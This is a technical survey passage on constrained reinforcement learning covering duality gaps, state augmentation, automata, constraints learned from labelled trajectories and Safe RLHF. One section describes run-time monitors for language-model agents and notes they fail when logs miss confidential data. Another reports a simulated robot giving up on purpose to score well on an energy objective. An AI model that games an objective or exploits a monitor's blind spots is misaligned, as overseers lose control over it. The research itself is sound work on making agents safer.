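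Longer runs also make learning harder. The main term in Kar and colleagues' convergence bound scales as $H^{3.5}/\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ runs of length $H$, so doubling the length takes about 128 times as many runs to keep the same bound. Actual training may need far fewer. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain derive a whole-trajectory gradient for the probability of staying safe, and a second version with lower variance.

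Under the permit rule, however, a memoryless courier can't earn more than 0.586 points within its budget, even if its gradient estimates are unbiased and highly accurate.

### Uncertain transition probabilities

A duality gap can also appear with Markovian costs if the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities and wants the policy to be safe in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a two-state example. Each step in the first state earns a reward of 1, and each step in the second earns a safety credit of 1. In the first state, the agent can stay or try to move to the second. An attempt to move fails with an unknown probability between 25% and 75%. After each visit to the second state, the agent returns to the first.

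The policy must earn enough safety credit even in the worst case, and it is also judged by its worst-case reward. The reward is lowest in the environment where attempts to move usually succeed, but the safety credit is lowest in the one where they usually fail. Reward and safety therefore depend on two different occupancy measures, one for each environment, so the usual proof doesn't apply.

The paper's numerical example requires a discounted safety credit of 1, but no policy can guarantee more than 0.22. With a requirement of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.5, the paper's formulas give a best feasible return of 1.727 and a multiplier value of 1.755, a gap of about 0.027.

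The gap also closes if the agent draws a deterministic policy at random at the start of each run and keeps it until the end. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, provided Slater's condition holds. In the two-state example, the agent would try to move at every opportunity in 45% of runs and never in the others, which earns 1.755. Ma and colleagues object that this changes the classical problem, in which a policy chooses its action probabilities afresh in each state.

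The problem can still be hard to solve once the gap is closed, because for a fixed multiplier the agent has to maximise a combination of two totals that each assume a different worst case. Zhang and colleagues show that the usual method of choosing the best action in each state doesn't always work. They give an efficient algorithm for one kind of uncertainty, in which the next state is usually predictable but, with a small fixed probability, can be any state.

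Ma and colleagues instead avoid multipliers. Their algorithm improves safety when the policy violates a constraint and otherwise improves the reward. Its guarantee includes an error that grows with the uncertainty about the transition probabilities. In a grid world with slippery ground, it learned a longer, safer route, while a method that ignored the uncertainty took the shortest one. The comparison shows the benefit of planning for the worst case, but not that multipliers would have failed. Ma and colleagues note that a multiplier method may converge to the best policy despite a duality gap.

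### Partly hidden states

Zaccaria and colleagues study agents that can't fully observe the current state, such as a robot with a noisy camera. The best policy may then depend on the entire history of observations and actions. Their method keeps only the last $l$ actions and the observations around them, and treats this window as the state of an ordinary CMDP.

The guarantee assumes that old information gradually stops mattering. If two agents have different beliefs about the hidden state, then each time both take the same action and see the same observation, the difference between their beliefs must shrink by at least a fraction $\kappa$. Using a window then changes the expected return and cost by at most

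$$\frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the error is at most 0.2 for a window of 10 actions and 0.006 for one of 15, while the total reward or cost can reach 10. If the designer lowers the budget by the maximum error, every policy that is feasible in the window model is also feasible in the real problem. This works only if some policy stays below the original budget by more than twice that error. The guarantee for the learning algorithm bounds the average loss of reward and the average violation over training, so it doesn't ensure that the final policy is feasible.

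Longer windows quickly become expensive. With four possible observations and two actions, there are about 4 billion different windows of 10 actions.

The assumption about old information also fails for many safety budgets. If a courier may have only one incident a month, an incident on the first day still matters just as much on the thirtieth. Two couriers with the same recent history can have different budgets left, and further identical deliveries won't remove that difference. A window covering the whole month would contain the necessary information, but so would a single entry recording whether an incident has occurred.

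## Adding the history to the state

Under the daily rule, the courier's state lacks just one fact, which is whether the first delivery had an incident. *State augmentation* supplies such facts in three steps:

1. Find a *record* of the past that is enough to judge the rule.
2. Add the record to the state and update it after every step.
3. Solve the enlarged problem as an ordinary MDP or CMDP.

It must be possible to update the record added to the state using only its current value and the latest step, and these two must also determine the cost. A complete log of the run meets both conditions but grows with every step, so designers look for a shorter record.

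For the courier, the number of incidents so far that day is enough. The problem then has three states instead of two: the first delivery, the second delivery after no incident, and the second delivery after an incident. If the designer forbids the shortcut in the third state, the best policy follows from working backwards through the day:

- After an incident, the courier has to take the main road, which is worth 0.
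- After a first delivery without an incident, the shortcut is worth 1.
- On the first delivery, the shortcut is worth $1 + 0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.5$, and the main road is worth $0 + 1 = 1$.

The resulting policy, "shortcut until incident", is memoryless in the enlarged problem because the current state contains everything it uses. The cost is also Markovian again, so the theorem on zero duality gaps applies to memoryless policies. In the day-permit example, recording whether the courier has already used the shortcut that day closes the gap of 0.414.

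### Cost spent so far

When accumulated cost is limited, the state usually includes the cost so far or, equivalently, the remaining budget. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) uses an example to show how much reward an agent can lose without this information. The first step costs either nothing or the entire budget, with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent can either do nothing or collect a reward of $x$ at a cost equal to the entire budget.

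An agent that can observe how much of its budget it has used collects the reward whenever the first step used none, and earns $x/2$ on average. A memoryless agent that collects the reward with any positive probability sometimes exceeds the budget, so to stay within it the agent must earn nothing, however large $x$ is. The courier loses less without memory, earning 1 point instead of 1.5.

A tighter limit on average cost doesn't help in this example. The first step alone uses half the budget on average, so no policy can meet a lower limit. A limit of exactly half the budget prevents every violation but also rules out the reward, and any higher limit allows some violations.

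McMahan and Zhu's method removes unsafe actions until no constraint is left:

1. Start with the initial state and an accumulated cost of 0.
2. For each pair of state and accumulated cost, allow only the actions that can't exceed the budget, even at their highest possible cost.
3. Add every pair that these actions can lead to, and repeat until the last step.
4. Work backwards to find the best policy, treating any pair with no allowed action as infinitely bad.

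The last step is necessary because an action can be safe now and still lead to a dead end. A car with 10 litres of fuel has enough to turn onto a motorway, but will run out if the next exit is 12 litres away. Working backwards rules out the turn. If every state has an action with zero cost, there are no dead ends.

The resulting policy is optimal and can be deterministic. A random policy keeps every run within budget only if every action it might take does so, and the agent can do at least as well by always taking the best of those actions.

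However, the enlarged problem can be very hard to solve. Suppose that at each step the agent can take or leave an item with a given value and weight, and the total weight must stay within a budget. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, even though the MDP has only one state and two actions. With 15 items there can be $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ different totals to track, and McMahan and Zhu's exact method took about a minute on a problem of this length.

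With two budgets, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard. Suppose the agent must put each number in a list into one of two piles, and each pile's budget is half the sum of the list. A feasible policy then has to split the numbers into two piles with equal sums, which is another NP-hard problem.

The difficulty comes from the number of different totals. If costs are non-negative whole numbers and the budget is 30, the running total has at most 31 values. For costs with many decimal places, McMahan and Zhu round the running total down to a multiple of a small unit. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best feasible policy but may exceed the budget by up to a margin the designer chooses. With a margin of 10%, problems with 100 steps took about 2 seconds to solve.

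A designer who can't allow the budget to be exceeded can run the same algorithm with the budget reduced by the margin. This can greatly lower the reward, because an action that uses up exactly the whole original budget is no longer allowed. But on random knapsack problems with up to 50 steps, the two versions obtained similar rewards even in the worst trials.

*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an efficient algorithm for problems with one constraint. The algorithm gets as close as the designer likes to the best policy that doesn't randomise. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) covers a fixed number of constraints of different types, including chance constraints, for which nobody had found a polynomial-time approximation. The resulting policy earns at least the optimal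 reward but may slightly exceed its limits.

The accumulated cost isn't a sufficient record for a limit on an average or a probability, because what the agent may do in one run depends on what it would do in others. The 2025 method therefore adds an allowance $b$ to the state. When the agent chooses an action, it also divides the allowance among the possible next states, so that

$$c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, b_{s'} \le b.$$

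In the earlier case, the courier's owner accepts two incidents on up to 10% of days, and the state includes the incident record. The courier starts with an allowance of 0.1 and takes the shortcut. It assigns an allowance of 0 if there is no incident, because it can then no longer break the rule, and 0.2 if there is one, which keeps the average at $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. After an incident, another shortcut breaks the rule half the time, so the courier may take it with probability 0.4. This is the same policy as before and earns 1.7 points. If the courier may not randomise, an allowance of 0.2 is too small for it to take the second shortcut.

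### Penalties on the enlarged state

A designer can use the record to penalise only the runs that break the rule, instead of forbidding actions. With any penalty above 2 points per rule-breaking day, the courier earns 1.5 points a day and commits no violations, as with the penalty for a failure state.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, apply this idea to any non-negative cost with a budget. The state includes the remaining budget $z$, which starts at $B$ and changes after each step to

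$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor for costs. Without discounting, this is ordinary subtraction. Once $z$ is negative, the agent gets a large penalty at every step in place of its usual reward.

They prove that the best policy needs only the original state and $z$. As the penalty grows, the optimal value approaches that of a problem with an infinite penalty, in which no run may exceed the budget. The theorem doesn't give a finite penalty large enough to keep every run within the budget, and sometimes none exists, as with the speeding lorry driver.

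Sauté RL changes only the environment, so it works with any standard learning algorithm. If training episodes start with different budgets, one policy can learn to handle them all. A courier trained with budgets of 0, 1 and 2 incidents could switch between these limits without retraining.

However, adding the budget to the state doesn't guarantee that training will find a safe policy. Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tests included such a method, and its worst runs still reached several times the limit.

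Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, also penalise only runs that exceed the budget, but they charge for the whole cost of those runs. If $y$ is the cost before a step and $c$ is the cost of that step, the new reward without discounting is

$$\tilde r = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } y + c \le B,\\ r - \lambda\,(y + c) & \text{if } y \le B < y + c,\\ r - \lambda\,c & \text{if } y > B. \end{cases}$$

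The middle line applies when the run first exceeds its budget, and penalizes everything counted against the budget up to then. A courier with two incidents gets no penalty for the first and a penalty of $2\lambda$ when the second happens. A shortcut after an incident is worth $1 - 0.5 \times 2\lambda = 1 - \lambda$, so the courier switches to the safe policy at $\lambda = 1$.

The general guarantees require larger weights. An earlier version of the paper, *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), proves that at most a fraction $\delta$ of runs exceed the budget if

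$$\lambda \ge \frac{R_{\text{free}} - R_{\text{safe}}}{\delta B},$$

where $R_{\text{free}}$ is the best return without any limit and $R_{\text{safe}}$ is the best return without violations. For the courier and a tolerance of 10%, this gives $(2 - 1.5)/(0.1 \times 1) = 5$, five times the weight at which the courier actually switches.

The guarantee is that the policy satisfies the constraint, but not that it earns the most reward the constraint allows. The courier never breaks the rule if the weight is above 1, but it then earns 1.5 points instead of the 1.7 that the 10% tolerance allows. With any weight below 1, it exceeds that tolerance by breaking the rule on 25% of days.

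Jiang and colleagues give a similar threshold for expected-cost constraints. Its denominator is the budget minus the highest average cost any policy can incur on runs within the budget, counting other runs as zero. With a limit of one incident a day on average, "shortcut until incident" has the highest such cost, 0.75, so the threshold is $0.5/0.25 = 2$. A courier that always takes the shortcut already meets this limit and needs no penalty, but the recommended weight makes it give up half a point.

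The paper's example shows a similar loss. An agent chooses between two routes that each have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and a third with a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. The average cost may be at most 4, and the agent must take each route at least 10% of the time. A weight of 1.1 makes the agent prefer the third route, whereas an ordinary Lagrangian needs a weight of 2.6 because it penalizes that route as well. Both methods then give an average reward of 4. Neither finds the best policy, since taking the third route half the time would give an average reward of 5.5 at an average cost of 4.

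Jiang and colleagues added their penalty to two standard learning algorithms, DQN and SAC, and averaged the results of five training runs per test. In an 8-by-8 grid with pits that each added a cost between 1 and 1.5, the limit on average cost was 2. Both algorithms stayed within this limit after 1,000 runs, while two earlier constrained methods exceeded it. Weights of 1, 5 and 10 all worked well, but a weight of 0.001 had almost no effect.

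In two simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 15, the SAC version earned the most reward among methods that met the limit. CPO earned about as much but exceeded the limit. The SAC version also avoids actions whose estimated total cost is above the limit, so the penalty may not be the only reason for its results. The experiments didn't test chance constraints.

### Automata for the order of events

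Some rules depend on which events have happened rather than on a total. These events can be tracked with an *automaton*, which has a finite number of internal states and moves between them when certain events occur. Suppose a kitchen robot may touch the salad after handling raw chicken only if it has washed its grippers in between. Each cell of the table gives the automaton's next state.

| Current state | Handles raw chicken | Washes grippers | Touches salad |
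|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Contaminated | Clean | Clean |
| Contaminated | Contaminated | Clean | Violated |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The designer runs the automaton alongside the environment and adds the automaton's state to the agent's. A robot that had 500 states now has at most 1,500. The cost is 1 when the automaton moves from "contaminated" to "violated", and it depends only on the enlarged state and the current action.

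A *reward machine* is an automaton that also sets the reward for each move. The kitchen designer could use one to subtract points for a violation or add points for washing at the right time. The 22-state automaton that Goodall and Belardinelli used for their safety rule tracks history in the same way. So does the courier's count of incidents, with one state each for zero, one and two.

An automaton has finitely many states, so it can't count without limit. If a robot must return every tool it borrows before leaving, the automaton needs a separate state for each possible number of tools still out, and the designer has to set a maximum for that number.

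### Blocking unsafe actions at run time

A record of past incidents can also make an agent safer without retraining. Suppose a courier has learned to always take the shortcut. If its owner adds a monitor that forces it onto the main road after an incident, the courier will follow the policy "shortcut until incident".

Several recent papers use monitors for language-model agents, which act by calling software tools. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor for agent skills, which come with written instructions on permissions and tool use. Typical rules allow an action only after a certain check, or forbid data from reaching certain places. The monitor compares the rules with a log of the run, using a solver that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true.

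*VIGIL* relies on a result by Schneider about what such monitors can enforce. It covers only rules whose violation occurs at a definite moment that an automaton can recognise, such as "Never delete a file without a backup". "Send the report eventually" is enforceable only with a deadline, because otherwise the agent could always send it later.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a method that checks each tool call a language model proposes and asks for another if the check fails. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it returns an error call that has no effect. The paper proves that if a run has followed the rules so far, it still follows them after any call the method returns. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent makes progress, since it could follow the rules by producing only errors.

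The error call serves the same purpose as a free action in McMahan and Zhu's method. When doing nothing is always safe, the monitor only has to block each forbidden action as it comes up. For the car near the motorway, it would also have to look ahead.

In *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees*, Cheang, Hulette and colleagues (2026) measured how temporal-logic rules affect the work of an agent that learns the grammar of specialised query languages. A language model picks each action, and the software rejects any choice that breaks a rule and asks the model for another. Most of the rules concern efficiency, such as a ban on retesting a grammar until the examples have changed.

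With these rules, the agent ran 3.8 times faster without a statistically significant loss in precision, which the researchers considered the most important measure. But on one of the three languages, recall fell from 56% to 18%. The agent also can't train on its test data, but this safeguard comes from the tools it is given rather than a temporal rule.

### Multipliers as part of the state

For a limit on a long-run average, the agent needs to know whether it has been over or under the limit so far. A Lagrange multiplier already contains this information. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore add the multiplier to the state. Written for a cost limit, their algorithm has two phases:

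1. *Training*: draw states and multipliers at random, and train one policy that maximises $r - \lambda c$ for every value of $\lambda$. The policy receives $\lambda$ as an input.
2. *Deployment*: start with $\lambda = 0$, run the policy for a fixed number of steps, update $\lambda$ using the costs that occurred, and repeat for as long as the agent operates.

The policy has already learned how to act at each value of the multiplier $\lambda$, so it doesn't have to relearn whenever $\lambda$ changes, unlike the agent in the monitoring example under ordinary training.

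They prove that the long-run average meets every constraint, assuming that some policy is strictly feasible, rewards and costs are bounded, the measured costs are unbiased, and the policy is optimal for every $\lambda$. Under the same assumptions, the average reward is at most $\eta b^2/2$ below the optimum, where $\eta$ is the step size and $b$ is the largest possible difference between a measured cost and its limit.

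Suppose the courier may break its rule on 10% of days, and its state contains the incident record and $\lambda$. It takes risky shortcuts while $\lambda$ is below 2. With one update per day and a step size of 0.1, $\lambda$ rises by 0.09 after a rule-breaking day and falls by 0.01 after any other day. In the long run, the courier loses at most $0.1 \times 0.9^2/2 \approx 0.04$ points a day.

But $\lambda$ takes about 130 days to reach 2, and until then the courier breaks the rule on about 25% of days. The theorem still holds, because a bad start doesn't affect an average over unlimited time. A smaller step size reduces the possible loss of points but lengthens the bad start. The theorem also doesn't provide a final policy that the designer could use with a fixed multiplier.

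In a simulated test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. The agent had no other reward to earn, so the test doesn't show how much reward an agent would lose by using the method.

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, also consider tasks that continue without end, such as controlling a radio transmitter's power while limiting the average delay. They record the accumulated violation $z$, with any slack subtracted, and change the reward to

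$$r + \Phi(z) - \Phi(z'),$$

where $z'$ is the accumulated violation after the step. The function $\Phi$ is zero while $z$ is negative. It then rises slowly at first and later in a straight line, which keeps each step's penalty bounded.

This formula is potential-based shaping without the condition that the final potential is zero. The agent's total reward therefore falls by $\Phi$ evaluated at the final accumulated violation, and this penalty enforces the constraint.

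The reward function in the enlarged problem also stays fixed during training, whereas a changing multiplier keeps altering what the agent must learn. With high probability, the lost reward and the accumulated violation over $T$ steps both grow no faster than about $\sqrt{T}$. With 100 times as many steps, the bound on the total violation grows about tenfold, so the bound on the average violation falls to about a tenth. Earlier efficient algorithms for this class of problems only had bounds of about $T^{2/3}$. The result assumes finitely many states and actions and a known margin by which some policy can stay within the limit. As with weak regret, slack can cancel violations in the accumulated total, so the guarantee covers only the average.

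### Joint chance constraints

A limit on the probability of failure can encourage an agent to fail deliberately if failed runs score well on the objective. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated robot that must reach a target with at least 60% probability while using as little energy as possible. Under the standard formulation, the robot sometimes gives up and stays near the start, which uses hardly any energy. In its other runs, it takes a long, safe route.

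Schmid and colleagues instead minimise the energy used in successful runs. A run's contribution now depends on its whole history, so they add to the state the energy used so far and whether the robot has entered an unsafe area. They prove that a memoryless policy in the enlarged problem is optimal for the new objective. The table gives the average energy use on four obstacle courses.

| Course | Failed runs: standard | Failed runs: new | Successful runs: standard | Successful runs: new |
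|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 6.85 | 16.38 | 16.23 |
| Narrow gap | 0.68 | 6.75 | 16.23 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 | 6.83 | 13.30 | 12.63 |
| Balls | 0.73 | 4.10 | 9.21 | 7.04 |

With the new objective, the robot fails because it attempts risky routes, not because it gives up. Its successful runs use between 1% and 24% less energy. Ignoring the energy use of failed runs makes sense when failure is irreversible, as in a plane crash, where the unburned fuel is of no use to the airline. But if failure only means that a room is a little too warm for an hour, the energy saved still counts.

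### The price of a larger state

Each record multiplies the number of states. Schmid and colleagues divide the robot's area into 2,500 squares and its energy use into 225 levels, giving 562,500 combinations. Finding the best policy for a single multiplier took between 80 and 110 seconds. Neural networks don't need a list of all the states, but training them took between 91 and 132 minutes and gave worse results on three of the four courses.

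Two budgets with 100 levels each have 10,000 combinations. In the average-reward method of Yu, Bae and Lee, the record has about $4T^{1.5}$ possible values for $T$ steps, or 4 million for 10,000 steps. Larger records also require more data. In McMahan and Zhu's guarantee, the number of training runs grows in proportion to the number of different cost totals.

Coarser records save computation but introduce errors. Schmid and colleagues prove a limit on how much less safe a policy can be in the real system than in a model that divides the state space into a grid. Halving the width of the grid cells roughly halves this limit, but it multiplies the number of cells by 4 in two dimensions and by 64 in six.

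The agent also has to observe its costs after training. A simulator can report every incident, but a courier on a real street depends on its sensors. If the sensors miss one incident in five, a courier that follows "shortcut until incident" takes a second shortcut after 20% of first incidents and breaks the rule on $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 5\%$ of days. Monitors for language-model agents have the same weakness, since a rule against sending out confidential data fails if the log doesn't mark the data as confidential.

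For some rules, no short record exists. If a cleaning robot must never enter the same room twice, its record has to include which rooms it has already entered. With 30 rooms, there are $2^{30}$ possible sets of rooms, more than a billion. For other rules, there is no agreement on what the record should contain. People may be able to watch a video of a drive and say whether it was considerate, but not list the facts that decided it. The training procedure then has to learn a record from their judgements.

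## Constraints learned from judgements of whole trajectories

To learn a safety rule from people's judgements, a designer collects runs, asks someone to label each one safe or unsafe, and trains a neural network to predict the labels. The network's predictions then replace the cost. Suppose the courier's owner has never stated the daily rule, but calls a day unacceptable whenever it has two incidents. Given enough labelled days, a network can learn to count incidents.

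A label on a whole day does not show which delivery was at fault. The network has to learn the rule, and the training procedure has to determine which actions to change.

### Dividing the verdict among the steps

*Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (Low, Kumar and Sanner, 2023) uses a recurrent network, which processes a run one step at a time and summarises the run so far in a list of numbers called the *hidden vector*. At the end, the network estimates the probability that the run falls into each category, such as mild, moderate or severe side effects. The designer limits the share of runs in each category, and each limit has its own Lagrange multiplier.

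In one version of the method, the policy learns only from the verdict on the whole run. If $\hat C(\tau)$ is the estimated probability of a severe side effect and $d$ is the share of runs that may have one, a run contributes

$$\bigl(\hat C(\tau) - d\bigr)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

to the gradient of the cost. If a 200-step drive contains one dangerous overtaking manoeuvre, training therefore makes all 200 actions less likely. The harmless actions also occur in safe drives, where training makes them more likely again, so the errors cancel over many runs. Until then the gradient is noisy, and the network's own mistakes add to the noise. Low and colleagues got significantly better results by computing the gradient through a known model of the environment, but designers often have no such model.

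*Credit assignment* avoids much of this noise by dividing the verdict among the steps. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, train a recurrent network that gives each step its own probability $p_t$ of being safe, such that

$$\log P(\text{the run is safe}) = \sum_t \log p_t.$$

Each $p_t$ depends on the current state, the action and the hidden vector. If nine steps have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.05, the whole run has a probability of less than 5%, almost entirely because of that one step. The quantity $-\log p_t$ is never negative and adds up over the run, so a constrained algorithm can treat it as an ordinary cost. The policy also receives the hidden vector, which makes this a form of state augmentation where the network learns the record instead of the designer choosing it.

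The designer wants at least a share $d$ of runs to be safe. To get a constraint that adds up over steps, Low and Kumar replace this with a stricter condition:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \log p_t\Bigr] \ge \log d.$$

The limit can be much stricter. Suppose $d$ is 0.9, and the network gives safe runs a probability of 1 and unsafe runs a probability of 0.01. The average on the left is then −4.6 times the share of unsafe runs, and $\log 0.9$ is −0.105, so at most 2.3% of runs may be unsafe instead of 10%. The limit becomes stricter as the probability the network gives unsafe runs gets closer to 0.

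Low and Kumar tested the method on simulated robots and vehicles with rules hidden from both the network and the agent. For example, a walking robot's average speed over the last 50 steps had to stay below a threshold, and a vehicle could spend at most 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone. For each task, a script labelled about 400,000 runs from an agent trained without a safety limit. The network then classified 97% to 99% of runs correctly.

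On these tasks, the method learned policies that met the target of 90% safe runs, judged by the hidden rule itself. A version that used the exact share of safe runs instead of the stricter condition missed the target on every task. Policies without access to the hidden vector did worse on three tasks but reasonably well on most. Low and Kumar suggest that the current state can partly reveal the history. For instance, a robot that is moving fast now has probably been moving fast for a while.

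The number of labels would be a problem outside a simulator. At ten seconds a run, a person would need about 1,100 hours to label 400,000 runs.

### TraCeS: learning with fewer labels

*TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) presents a method that keeps collecting labels during training but needs only a few thousand. After each step, a network estimates the probability $P_t$ that the run is safe so far. The step's score is the ratio $P_t / P_{t-1}$, with $P$ equal to 1 before the first step. The product of these scores is the estimate for the whole run, because the intermediate probabilities cancel.

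Suppose the courier has an incident on both deliveries, and the network's estimate falls to 0.9 after the first and 0.09 after the second.

| Delivery | Estimate afterwards | Score | Cost, $-\log(\text{score})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Second | 0.09 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The second shortcut, which the daily rule forbids, gets nearly all of the cost.

The method assumes that the estimate can never rise, so an unsafe run stays unsafe. This suits limits on a running total of non-negative costs but not rules that let a later refund make up for overspending.

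In the experiments, a run was safe if its total cost was at most 25, but the network received only the labels, which a script again generated. Low and Kumar compared TraCeS with a Lagrange multiplier method that was given the true cost and budget, and with a simpler model that learned a budget and a cost for each state-action pair. The table shows the average cost on four of the twelve tasks.

| Task | True cost and budget | Simpler learned model | TraCeS |
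|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 29.1 | 284.2 | 17.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 2.1 | 99.7 | 22.4 |
| CarCircle2 | 28.3 | 44.0 | 11.9 |
| Walker2d | 10.3 | 16.7 | 24.1 |

TraCeS had an average cost below 25 on all twelve tasks. It earned less reward than the method given the true cost on HalfCheetah (2,373 against 3,008) and more on Hopper (1,611 against 1,046). However, Low and Kumar measured average costs, while the labels apply to individual runs. The average on Walker2d was 24.1, so a fair number of runs there may have exceeded 25.

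They attribute the simpler model's trouble to an ambiguity in the labels. If the model adds the same constant to the budget and to every run's total cost, its predictions stay the same, so the labels can't determine either number. But the constraint also stays the same, so this ambiguity can't fully explain the failures. Another possible cause is that the simpler model limits an average, so runs with an estimated cost far below the budget can offset runs above it, whereas a safe run in TraCeS can at best add a cost of zero.

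Low and Kumar also found that the learned cost peaked around the moment when a run's true total cost reached 25, mostly within the next five steps, and stayed low during long stretches without any true cost.

TraCeS starts with a network that is about 95% accurate on existing data. As the policy changes, its runs become less like those the network learned from, so TraCeS keeps retraining the network on a mixture of old and new runs. It uses the network's uncertainty in its scores to select runs for labelling. On eight of the tasks, this required about 2,700 to 5,800 labels. Labelling every training run gave similar results.

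### Rules in plain language

Sometimes people can state a rule in words but not as a cost function. In *From Text to Trajectory*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024) train a system to recognise when a run breaks a written rule, such as "After you touch lava, don't step on grass". One network turns the run into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for the rule. Training makes the two lists similar when the run breaks the rule and dissimilar when it doesn't. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the system reports a violation and assigns a cost of 1.

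A second component gives smaller costs to earlier steps that brought the violation closer. Under the lava rule, touching lava is allowed but makes the next patch of grass forbidden, so the agent receives a cost for touching lava. In another example, the agent has 20 health points and loses 3 on lava and 2 on grass. Lava gets a higher cost than grass, and both costs rise as the agent's health runs out.

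The training data came from random exploration, and a program wrote the descriptions from templates. The researchers used over 200 rules about counts, sequences, distances and simple arithmetic. They then trained agents on a grid and on a robot navigation task, where breaking a rule ended the run. The table shows the share of runs that broke a rule.

| Task and method | True cost | Learned cost | Learned cost without charges for earlier steps |
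|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Lagrange multiplier | 61% | 28% | 56% |
| Grid, PID control | 40% | 28% | 52% |
| Navigation, Lagrange multiplier | 26% | 19% | 35% |
| Navigation, PID control | 35% | 11% | 29% |

The learned cost worked better than the true cost because it came earlier. The true cost arrived only after a run had broken the rule, so the agent had to work out which of up to 200 steps had led to the violation. Removing the learned cost from earlier steps eliminated most of the advantage. With a third algorithm, the grid agent broke slightly fewer rules without these earlier costs (43% against 48%) but earned only about half the reward.

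On the grid, the multiplier method earned the same reward with either cost, so the added costs did no visible harm there. But unlike potential-based shaping, they don't cancel out over a run, so they could discourage harmless behaviour in other tasks. The detector found 98% of violations, but about 19% of the runs it flagged had broken no rule. More than a quarter of grid runs still broke a rule, so Dong and colleagues' method is far from being able to enforce a strict ban.

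### Judgements from a vision-language model

A general-purpose model could supply judgements without any labelling. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tried this with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description. Driving simulators usually register a collision cost only on impact, so the researchers hoped CLIP would provide a warning by recognising when a car was about to crash.

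They used the scores for matching descriptions of good driving to add a small bonus to the reward, and included the average score for matching descriptions of danger in the multiplier update. They left the cost of a collision unchanged, with a budget of 25. The table shows the share of runs that were catastrophes, the paper's term for runs with a cost above 100.

| Task | Ordinary multiplier | With CLIP scores |
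|---|---|---|
| Driving, light traffic on a small map | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Driving, medium traffic and map | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Driving, heavy traffic on a large map | 31.6% | 19.4% |
| Reaching a goal among hazards | 13.2% | 12.7% |

CLIP scores helped in heavy traffic, hurt in light traffic and made no detectable difference in the other two tasks. The sizes of the effects are uncertain. The light-traffic comparison used three training runs per method. In heavy traffic, the improvement from CLIP scores was 12 percentage points, but two sets of runs with the same settings differed by about 8.

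The danger scores did not cause the improvement. When Tetteh and Fleming removed them from the recorded multiplier updates, the multiplier changed by at most 0.00036. The update also used an average over thousands of steps, which discards the timing, so the agent could not have learned from it when a crash was coming, even with a perfect warning signal.

The scores themselves didn't predict collisions either on a racing track where the researchers checked the 40 steps before each one. CLIP's scores tended to be slightly lower in those steps than at other times. This included the danger score, which should have risen. The researchers didn't run this check on the driving tasks, so the scores might still predict collisions there.

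Some of the improvement in heavy traffic may come from driving less. With CLIP scores, 28.6% of runs had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% under the ordinary multiplier. The problem was severe on the racing track, where none of 1,000 test runs completed any of the seven stages and a lower cost mostly meant that the car had covered less ground.

### Safe RLHF: separate models for reward and cost

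A language model writes its response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an MDP in which each token is an action and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. A response is then a trajectory, and because the state already contains its whole history, the model, unlike the courier, needs no extra record. But nobody can write a formula for "harmful", and people can judge a response only after reading it.

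In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A single preference has to cover both helpfulness and safety, which often conflict. For example, when a user asks how to commit a crime, the most helpful response is to explain, but the safest is to refuse.

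Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, therefore ask for separate judgements. Crowdworkers mark each response as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and they rank responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A reward model learns from the first ranking. A *cost model* $C$ learns from the second and from the safety labels, using

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ is more harmful than } y_2) = \sigma\bigl(C(y_1) - C(y_2)\bigr), \qquad \Pr(y \text{ is harmful}) = \sigma\bigl(C(y)\bigr),$$

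where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. A cost of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance that the response is harmful and a cost of −2 to a 12% chance, so zero marks the boundary.

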